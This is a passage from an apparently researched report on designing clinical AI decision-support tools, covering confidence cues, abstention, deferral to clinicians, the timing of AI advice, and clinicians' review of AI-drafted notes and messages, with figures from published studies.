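- Orange meant that it was at or above the benchmark but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then the usual safety warnings stayed on the screen.

As in the earlier trial, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Under the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points and each correct supporting or opposing finding earns one, so the score depends heavily on getting the diagnosis right. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

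This result is encouraging, but the interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. The result is also a difference in reasoning scores, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many more of the planted errors the physicians caught.

We also can't tell which cue helped, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful with every recommendation while the traffic light added nothing. Equally, the traffic light may have helped while the benchmark figure added nothing. To find out, researchers would need four groups: one with no cues, one with only the benchmark figure, one with only the traffic light, and one with both. The answer matters to a hospital because displaying a benchmark figure costs almost nothing, whereas the traffic light requires three models to assess every recommendation.

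The traffic light also depends on the checking models not sharing ChatGPT's errors. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80% (an invented figure). If the three checkers rate a wrong recommendation at 90%, 85% and 35%, the average is 70% and the light is red. If all three share the mistake and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for many correct recommendations. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that models make independently, but not of mistakes they all make, such as following the same outdated guideline.

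The registered checkers were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which had also supplied the advice. Having a model check its own advice may work less well in practice than in the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and a model is probably more likely to flag an error that someone else inserted than one it made itself.

### How abstention works

To set up abstention, a team runs the tool on past cases with known answers, sorts the cases by the tool's confidence, and chooses a threshold. From then on, any case below the threshold goes to a person without an answer from the tool. The team then measures the error rate on the cases the tool still answers, and the number and difficulty of the cases sent to people.

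In an invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. Withholding its answers in the 200 least certain cases leaves 30 errors in 800, so the rate falls to 3.75%. The table also shows what might happen if the team withheld another 200 answers.

| Cases withheld | Errors in the cases kept | Error rate | Tool's errors in the latest 200 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
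| 0 | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | – |
| 200 | 30 of 800 | 3.75% | 50 (25%) |
| 400 | 18 of 600 | 3% | 12 (6%) |

If the team withheld 200 cases at random, it would expect to remove only 16 errors, leaving the error rate at 8%. The improvement comes entirely from the tool's lower confidence in its wrong answers.

The fall from 8% to 3.75% leaves out what happens to the 200 cases that people receive. If nobody reviews the tool's remaining answers and people get a share *h* of the withheld cases wrong, the total number of errors is

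$$30 + 200h$$

This is lower than the original 80 only if people are wrong in fewer than 25% of the withheld cases. Withholding the next 200 is worthwhile only if people are wrong in fewer than 6% of them. A doctor's usual error rate is a poor guide to *h*, because cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too. These cases may also take longer than average, so passing a fifth of the cases to people can mean passing on much more than a fifth of the work.

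Sometimes the tool is uncertain only because information is missing. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) proposes that clinical language models choose between answering, asking for more information and deferring to a clinician. If a blood test is missing, requesting it may be more useful than sending a doctor the incomplete record. According to the paper, unnecessary deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' workload, and no clinically validated standard exists for deciding when deferral is appropriate. Its experiments used synthetic cases.

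### CoDoC and the choice between clinician and AI

A threshold based only on the tool's confidence does not account for whether a person would do better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with CoDoC, a small program that takes the confidence score from an existing diagnostic AI and decides whether to use the AI's answer or send the case to clinicians. CoDoC needs no access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a product it cannot modify.

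CoDoC learns from past cases for which developers have the AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion and the correct answer. For each possible score *z*, it estimates how sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the process clears) would change if clinicians made the decision instead of the AI. CoDoC combines the changes as

$$A(z) = \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{sensitivity}}(z) + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{specificity}}(z)$$

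The weight λ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the clinic values finding disease over avoiding false alarms. If *A(z)* is positive, the case goes to clinicians. Estimates from a few cases are erratic, so the researchers smoothed them across neighbouring scores.

Researchers tested CoDoC, which defers some cases to radiologists, on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Sending only the deferred cases through this process would have reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, with the same cancer detection rate.

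CoDoC partly made up for the AI's weaknesses in particular groups. In women over 70, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the radiologist. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women's cases and recovered much of the lost specificity. It still did not outperform the radiologist. The AI also did worse on a new group of patients in the United States. After the researchers tuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination of the AI and the radiologists did better than either alone.

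The tuberculosis results show when deferral adds little. Using chest X-rays from Bangladesh, the researchers combined CoDoC with five commercial AI systems, and it improved three of them. The other two were much better than the radiologists. CoDoC barely improved these two even when the researchers let it train on the test cases, which should have given it an unfair advantage. The two systems' confidence scores did not identify enough cases in which a radiologist would have done better.

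All of this was simulated using decisions that clinicians had already made without the AI. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, described the settings as "hypothetical". Radiologists may read a case differently if they know it was difficult for an AI.

### Later tests and the prostate MRI case

Of two more recent breast screening studies, one found a smaller reduction in radiologists' workload and the other provides more realistic evidence. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past mammograms from the Dutch screening programme, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI cleared or recalled a woman alone only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. Healthcare in Europe reports a detection rate of 6.6 cancers per 1,000 and a recall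 rate of 23.7 per 1,000, both similar to standard double reading. But radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*.

One of the researchers told RSNA "We're not there yet" when asked about sending some women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms. Elías-Cabot and colleagues have since tried something close to this in a prospective study of 31,301 women in Spain, covered in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists did not read the examinations that the AI classified as low-risk, about two thirds of the total. But a tool may give a low risk score to an image it handles badly, so low risk is not quite the same as high confidence.

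Deferral has also spread beyond screening. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and differences like this make deferral worthwhile.

Designers must also decide whether to show clinicians the AI's reasoning about a case it defers to them. CoDoC sends deferred cases through the normal process without AI. A small trial registered in 2026, listed by Tundra Space, uses a system that accepts low-uncertainty answers without review but gives physicians the model's reasoning and the results of an automated audit for uncertain ones. This design may save time, but it exposes physicians to the model's argument in the cases where the model is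 most likely to be wrong.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a more cautious form of automation for prostate MRI. Software examines a scan and relevant clinical information for signs of significant prostate cancer. If it rules this out with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists review all other scans, including less certain negative results and scans that probably show cancer.

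Radiologists can therefore correct the software's false alarms, but they don't see the scans in which it confidently misses a cancer. Because no radiologist has looked at a scan that the software clears, none can give reasons for the diagnosis. The hospital can only explain why it chose the threshold and what error rate it accepted. The paper presents the workflow as a legal case study and reports no clinical results of its own, although it cites earlier work in which filtering out straightforward cases reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

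### How abstention fails

Abstention does not catch errors the tool makes with high confidence. In the invented example, these are the 30 errors left among the 800 cases, and raising the threshold enough to remove 12 of them would send 200 more cases to people. A tool may also assign high confidence to an image from an unfamiliar scanner, because it was not trained to treat such images as doubtful. A threshold that worked at launch can stop working as patients or equipment change.

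Withholding uncertain answers may let more errors through if users then treat every answer the tool gives as safe. Suppose staff review all 1,000 outputs and catch half of the 80 errors, so 40 get through. The tool then starts withholding 200 uncertain answers, which leaves 30 errors in the other 800. Staff check those 800 less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors, so 24 get through. If they also get 10% of the 200 withheld cases wrong, that adds 20 errors, for a total of 44. Four more errors now reach patients, although the error rate in the answers shown has fallen from 8% to under 4%.

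Telling users that a tool has abstained can mislead them. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. One possible explanation is that some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find.

When the tool withholds an answer, leaving the space blank is particularly risky because it can look the same as a negative result. If the tool instead displays "Not assessed: no blood count since Tuesday", the nurse knows that the patient still needs to be assessed and which test to order. To find errors the tool makes with confidence, the hospital also needs people to assess a random sample of the cases the tool did answer, before they see its answers.

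## Choosing when advice appears and how easily it can be accepted

Once radiologists have seen a tool's answer, they can no longer read the scan independently of it. People who start from someone else's number or opinion tend to end up close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured a systematic shift towards the AI's predictions once users could see them. Designers therefore have to decide when advice appears, and how much effort it takes to accept or reject it.

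The simplest option is to show the advice alongside the case. A tool can also withhold its advice until the user records a judgement, asks for the advice, or records a judgement that differs from it. Withholding advice is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Clinicians used such steps before AI, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

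### Early evidence for making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into AI design. In its experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

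| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing versions more than tripled the share of correct choices on the questions the AI got wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, so most of the harm from wrong advice remained. Overall accuracy barely changed. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which to choose.

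Participants found the forcing versions more complex but, on average, liked them only slightly less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people who most liked and trusted their version tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction scores are a poor basis for choosing between interfaces.

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice from a much more accurate AI. Online participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

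In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it for about 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better or worse than with automatic advice. People seemed to request advice when they were unsure, and they then followed both correct and incorrect advice more often than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't request it, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its corrections.

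Advice on request depends on users knowing when they need help. A doctor who is confident but wrong will not ask for it. Jacobs's on-demand explanations have the same weakness.

In a later experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answers. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions. The totals are sums of the published figures.

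| Type of error | Advice at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The second row shows the main danger of this design. When the AI was wrong, participants made the same mistake in about a quarter of their first answers, and nothing on the screen prompted them to look again. In a hospital, a tool and its users may often make the same mistakes because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both.

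The published figures also imply that the AI was right in only about 64% of the disagreements, although it was right on about 92.5% of all pairs. Most of its correct answers were on pairs that people also got right. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who is right when the AI and a user disagree, and showing "92.5% accurate" beside a disagreement would make users trust the tool's answer too much.

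Participants kept 84% of their correct first answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept 41% of their wrong first answers when it rightly contradicted them. None of the participants checked faces professionally, and Kokje and colleagues note that there were few wrong predictions to analyse.

### Clinicians who answer first

Professionals can be even more attached to a first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output with the image, and the other had to record provisional findings first.

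The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their findings. They took no longer to complete the task, which surprised the researchers. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording an answer may have made them more committed to it in cases where another look would have been useful.

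Although the AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, the group that saw its advice first did only slightly better, because they also adopted its mistakes. The order of advice made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists look carefully for those anyway.

Physicians in another study readily changed their answers. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% with the male patient and from 63% to 80% with the female patient.

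The trial randomised the patient's appearance but not when physicians saw the advice. All of them answered before seeing it, and none reconsidered their answer without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering. The trial also used a single case. Only 12% of the physicians initially made the correct choice, to send the patient to the emergency department, so good advice could improve many answers.

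The same willingness to change could do harm when the advice is bad. By May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes answered the emergency question differently, recommending a stress test within two or three days. The trial does not show how many physicians would have rejected that suggestion.

### A direct comparison of AI-first and AI-second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised when 70 US physicians could use a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Each physician worked through up to six written cases. The 27 in the AI-first group could use the tool from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with ordinary resources, pasted their answers into the tool, and then revised or kept them.

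| | Ordinary resources | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference in scores between the AI groups was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in time. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When the researchers left out six AI-second physicians who had not followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case, a statistically significant difference.

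Having physicians answer first did make it possible to detect when their answers got worse after they consulted the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of the AI-second cases. Such declines can't be detected in an AI-first group, because those physicians give no earlier answer for comparison.

The order also affected the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but in a sample of AI-second cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched AI-first cases. A physician who believes the AI reached the same conclusion independently may only be seeing their own answer repeated. Developers can prevent this by sending the model the case alone, saving its answer, and only then letting it compare that answer with the physician's.

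### Why the findings conflict

Delaying advice generally makes people follow it less. Whether that helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. With *e* again standing for the tool's error rate, let *g* be the gain in users' accuracy when the tool is wrong and *l* the loss when it is right. Delay improves average accuracy if

$$e \times g > (1-e) \times l$$

In the meal experiment, *g* was 19 percentage points and *l*, estimated from the averages, was about 5 points. At those values, forcing would raise average accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The estimate is rough, but it helps explain why delaying advice seems useful in experiments where the AI makes many errors and makes little difference with an AI that is right 92.5% of the time. In the Stanford-led comparison of AI-first and AI-second, the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians using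 it, so following it more was mostly a good idea.

Average accuracy is the wrong target when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If accepting a wrong output did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, then by the same calculation, forcing would be the better choice once the tool was wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

The kind of advice probably matters too. The veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score for each finding, which gave them little reason to abandon their own reading. GPT-4 gave the physicians written reasons, and in the chest-pain case it worked from a text that explicitly mentioned a subtle abnormality in the heart tracing, which some physicians may have missed in the image. New information like this is a good reason to change an answer, but a fluent argument can also persuade people to change their answers without telling them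 anything new.

### Giving people something to compare

A tool can show advice immediately and give users a quick way to test it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians an AI diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The physicians could then compare the patient's image with the examples. The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays with different kinds of help.

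| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians did best on average with the example images, but the confidence intervals for the three kinds of AI help overlap widely. When the AI was wrong, the examples made almost no difference. Wrong advice also did little harm in this study, probably because the AI had failed on difficult images that most physicians misread anyway.

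All four examples illustrate the diagnosis the AI has chosen. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for a mass, the user sees four examples of masses and has to notice that the patient's image doesn't match. Also showing examples of the most likely alternative might make the mismatch easier to see, though Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

### Matching the sequence to the case

No sequence is best for every task, and a single hospital might reasonably use all of them.

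| When advice appears | What it protects | Cost in time | Cases that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Quick use of right advice | Reading the advice | Emergencies, and tasks at which the tool is clearly better than its users |
| After a recorded judgement | An opinion independent of the tool | From nothing to about a minute and a half per case in the two studies of clinicians | Serious, unhurried decisions that users can make unaided |
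| On request | Users' concentration | A click when they want help | Routine work by people who can tell when they are unsure |
| Only on disagreement | Against slips by the user, with few interruptions | A first judgement on every case and a second look at some | Frequent yes-or-no decisions in which users and tool make different mistakes |

An alert for a deteriorating patient should appear immediately, because the main risk is that nobody checks on the patient. A radiologist deciding whether a woman needs a biopsy usually has time to record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. That record makes it easier to give reasons for the final decision, and it may affect how jurors view a radiologist who reads a scan twice, first without the advice and then with it.

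Users' experience complicates the choice of when to show advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, users who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI, which protected them from its errors but may have led them to underuse good advice. Making such users record their own judgment before they see the advice could entrench their underreliance. Junior users are more easily led by the tool, but they may also have less of an independent opinion to record.

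A recorded judgement is useful only if it is genuine, and a busy doctor who must fill in a box to unlock the advice may type anything. The hospital should check a sample of these entries. If many are blank or identical, it should drop the step or reserve it for fewer cases.

### Whether a colleague's challenge is a safeguard

In hospitals, other people often influence how a doctor uses advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI and could revise the original choice. Four of the six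 recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if we include cases where the physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion and assume the colleague would have rejected the advice.

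These physicians did much better than the radiologists who saw wrong labels on mammograms. They had already chosen a dose, so they could compare it with the recommendation. But the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was under time pressure, and the researchers asked directly about stopping. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much choosing a dose first helped.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or return more often to the chart and monitor. They probably noticed the errors because they had done most of their checking before the advice appeared.

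In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, changed their decision, and both went from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

The nurse's challenge therefore failed as a safeguard, but it was also a poor model of a good second check. The script covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the law, whereas a real nurse might point out that the patient's blood pressure is already high, which the doctor can verify on the monitor. To provide a useful check, a colleague should assess the patient independently and give reasons from the evidence. Two people who discuss whether to trust the AI can easily persuade each other to make an error.

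Asking for senior help looks more promising. Physicians wanted it in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, and juniors wanted it much more often than seniors. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some tools only where senior advice is available, which would require a senior to be reachable by phone during night shifts.

### Accepting, editing and rejecting

The controls can influence even a doctor who has judged the advice correctly. If accepting takes one click on a large green button and rejecting means opening a menu, the design favours acceptance. Accept, edit and reject should be equally visible and take about the same effort. Editing matters because much advice is partly right. A doctor who wants to halve a recommended dose should not have to choose between accepting the wrong dose and writing a new order.

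The screen should also start with no decision selected, and pressing Enter should not count as agreement. When an answer is pre-filled, no one can tell whether the user chose it or overlooked the question. In the veterinary study, every finding started as absent, so a radiologist who forgot to consider a finding recorded the same answer as one who had looked and found nothing. But requiring 33 answers for every image would be tedious, and users would soon click through them without thinking. A sensible compromise is to require an active answer only for the few findings that would be dangerous to miss.

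Dangerous orders are an exception to equal effort and should be harder to accept. The prescribing system can block a dose above a fixed maximum or require a second clinician to confirm it. The hospital's pharmacists should set these limits independently of the AI, and the limits should apply whether a person or a tool proposed the dose. The limits will not catch every dangerous order. One unsafe recommendation in the simulation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure, but the same dose might be within the normal range for another patient.

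If a tool's output takes effect without approval, staff need a stop button at the bedside that works immediately. Designers must decide exactly what it stops. Suddenly cutting off a vasopressor can make blood pressure collapse, so the button should stop the AI from changing the dose and leave the drug running at a rate a clinician has set.

Staff will also stop some safe advice. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe (an invented figure) and staff stop recommendations at the rates in the simulation. They would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 276 stops would be reasonable, because doctors disagree about the best dose in sepsis. If a hospital criticised staff for unnecessary stops, they would soon stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe.

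### Too many interruptions

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many warnings, especially ones that rarely matter. Suppose a ward doctor gets 60 pop-up warnings in a shift, of which three require action. Reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, or 20 minutes per shift, while closing one takes a second. After a few weeks, the doctor closes the warnings without reading them, including the three that require action, because they all look the same.

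Adding a warning in response to one missed error can make users more likely to miss others. Cognitive forcing has the same problem. Requiring doctors to enter their own answer before they see the AI's may make them think when it happens twice a day, but at 60 times a day it becomes a routine step to get through.

A tool should interrupt only when the possible harm is serious, the user can do something about it now, and nobody has already dealt with it. Other messages can go in a list that staff read when they have time. Before removing a warning that users often override, the hospital should check a sample of the patients involved to see whether users were right to dismiss it.

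### Asking for reasons without rewarding agreement

Many systems ask users to explain why they rejected advice. The reasons are useful because "already treated" and "wrong patient's result" require very different fixes. But if only rejection requires an explanation, accepting becomes the easier choice. If accepting takes one second and rejecting with a reason takes 20, a doctor who is fairly sure that the tool is wrong will still reject the advice. One who is only uneasy may accept it, even though unease is often the first sign of an error.

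The records also become lopsided, because they contain a written reason for each override, which someone can criticise later, but only a click when a doctor accepts a wrong output. This encourages doctors to agree with the tool to protect themselves, and it conflicts with Sokol's rule, which requires reasons for accepting advice as well as overriding it.

Hospitals can ask doctors for reasons both when they accept advice and when they reject it, without asking every time. For high-risk decisions, such as stopping an essential drug, hospitals can request a short reason whatever the doctor decides. For routine decisions, they can request reasons for a small random sample of acceptances and rejections. A few one-tap options and an optional text box are enough, provided the options for accepting name evidence, such as "confirmed on examination" or "checked the laboratory report". An option labelled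 only "agree with AI" would not record a reason.

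## Checking notes, messages and summaries that AI drafts

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note accepts every statement in it. The note might contain several symptoms, three drug doses, an allergy, a test result and a plan, and one of these could be wrong while the rest are right. To check the note properly, the doctor has to check each statement and then look for anything missing.

AI scribes write many of these drafts. A scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Similar tools draft replies to patients' messages and summarise long records.

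### Why errors in drafts are easy to miss

Older dictation software often made obvious mistakes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 dictated notes with the original recordings. In one note, the software had turned "lamotrigine therapy" into "layman will try therapy". A language model's mistakes can be harder to spot because it writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true. When an AI scribe in California wrongly added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, the instruction looked like ordinary medical advice.

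When software leaves words out of a draft, the reviewer has nothing on the page to question. One doctor in the dictation study prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped the last two words, and neither the transcriptionist who corrected the text nor the doctor who signed it put them back. The signed note therefore listed the drug as a regular dose.

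A doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission, and that memory fades. In a trial of AI scribes at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, one medical officer described finding a long passage in a draft and not knowing whether the conversation had happened: "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation" (quoted in Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*). Delays in signing are common, and half of the dictated notes were still unsigned 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them.

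### What the reviewer can compare the draft with

The difficulty of the check depends on what the reviewer already knows.

| Draft | Evidence at hand | What is hardest to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Note on a visit the clinician attended | Memory, the patient (until they leave), the recording if it still exists | Details the clinician has forgotten |
| Reply to a patient's message | The message, the record, medical knowledge | An urgent symptom that the draft ignores |
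| Summary of a record nobody has read in full | Only the record itself | Anything the summary leaves out |

Even a perfect transcript of a visit leaves out things that the clinician who was there knows. One doctor interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* usually adds "pertinent negatives" that the AI missed, which are symptoms whose absence matters, such as a stiff neck in a patient with a headache. Other facts are visible but not spoken. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had pharmacists act out interviews about patients' medicines while wearing camera glasses. An AI scribe that received only the sound left out 358 of 2,160 pieces of information, but with the video it left out 10. It recorded a medicine's strength and form correctly 28% of the time from sound alone and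 97% with video, because the box was in view.

A drafted reply can give dangerous advice even when all its facts are correct. To catch this, the reviewer has to read the patient's message and decide what response it needs, which is most of the work of answering it.

Summaries are the hardest of these drafts to check. In 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego tried a summarising tool built into their record system and commented on 147 of its summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, counted 46 reports of missing information and only five of hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source). The count includes only the omissions that the physicians noticed. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.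 The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in very little text, and newer models can take in far more. But the tool had already received the note about the transplant assessment, so a larger limit would not necessarily have prevented that omission.

A false explanation in a summary can be hard to catch when the event it explains really happened. An AI summary examined in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* said that a patient's doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. According to the full record, the next blood test had not yet taken place, and the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting one. A reader who checked only the current dose would have found nothing wrong.

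### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated the quality of 356 of the drafts. They scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk) according to the harm it might do if nobody corrected it (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

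| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something from the conversation that the draft gets wrong or attributes to the wrong person. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Altogether, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. One wrongly recorded diabetes, another gave the wrong dose in the plan, and a third left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue.

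A larger study by Asgari and colleagues also found that omissions were more common than hallucinations, but that a smaller share of them were serious. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for the study. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. According to *For the record*, a review of research on scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), 44% of the hallucinations could have done major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Hospitals should therefore design their checks to catch both.

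The UC Davis figures are rough because volunteers rated drafts of their own visits. Volunteers may forgive an AI scribe's mistakes more readily than colleagues who never asked to use one, or they may be better at using it. The hospital asked each physician for 20 ratings, but most gave fewer, and the busiest may have rated the least. Each physician also judged severity alone, so two might have scored the same mistake differently.

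Self-rating particularly affects the figure for omissions, which is probably lower than the true rate. The physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a physician who had forgotten that the patient mentioned a rash could not report that it was missing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare each note with a transcript.

The pilot did not compare the scribe's notes with notes physicians wrote themselves, which also have gaps. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more prone to hallucinations and irrelevant detail. A scribe could therefore make records more complete and still add a kind of error that clinicians rarely had to look for in their own writing.

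### How many errors review removes

The pilot measured errors in drafts, but the number that remain after the physician signs is what matters to patients. The dictation study measured this for an older technology. Of the 217 notes, 138 contained clinically significant errors as the software produced them, 32 after professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and 17 after physicians reviewed and signed it.

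O'Kane and colleagues cite this fall, from 63.6% of notes to 7.8%, as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the fall came from the transcriptionists, who had the recording and whose job was to correct the text. Physicians then reduced the number of notes with significant errors by about half. Some clearly had not read closely, because 16 signed notes still contained the rows of question marks that transcriptionists leave for physicians to replace when they cannot make out a word. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant. With an AI scribe, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the clinician's review is the only one.

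A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, tested review of AI-drafted replies directly. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

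- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of the errors. Only one physician corrected all four, and only five flagged the problem with the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

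The study was small, and the patients were fictional. A doctor who knows the child might have worried sooner. On the other hand, these physicians had only 18 messages and knew researchers would look at their answers, while doctors answer real messages on top of a day's appointments.

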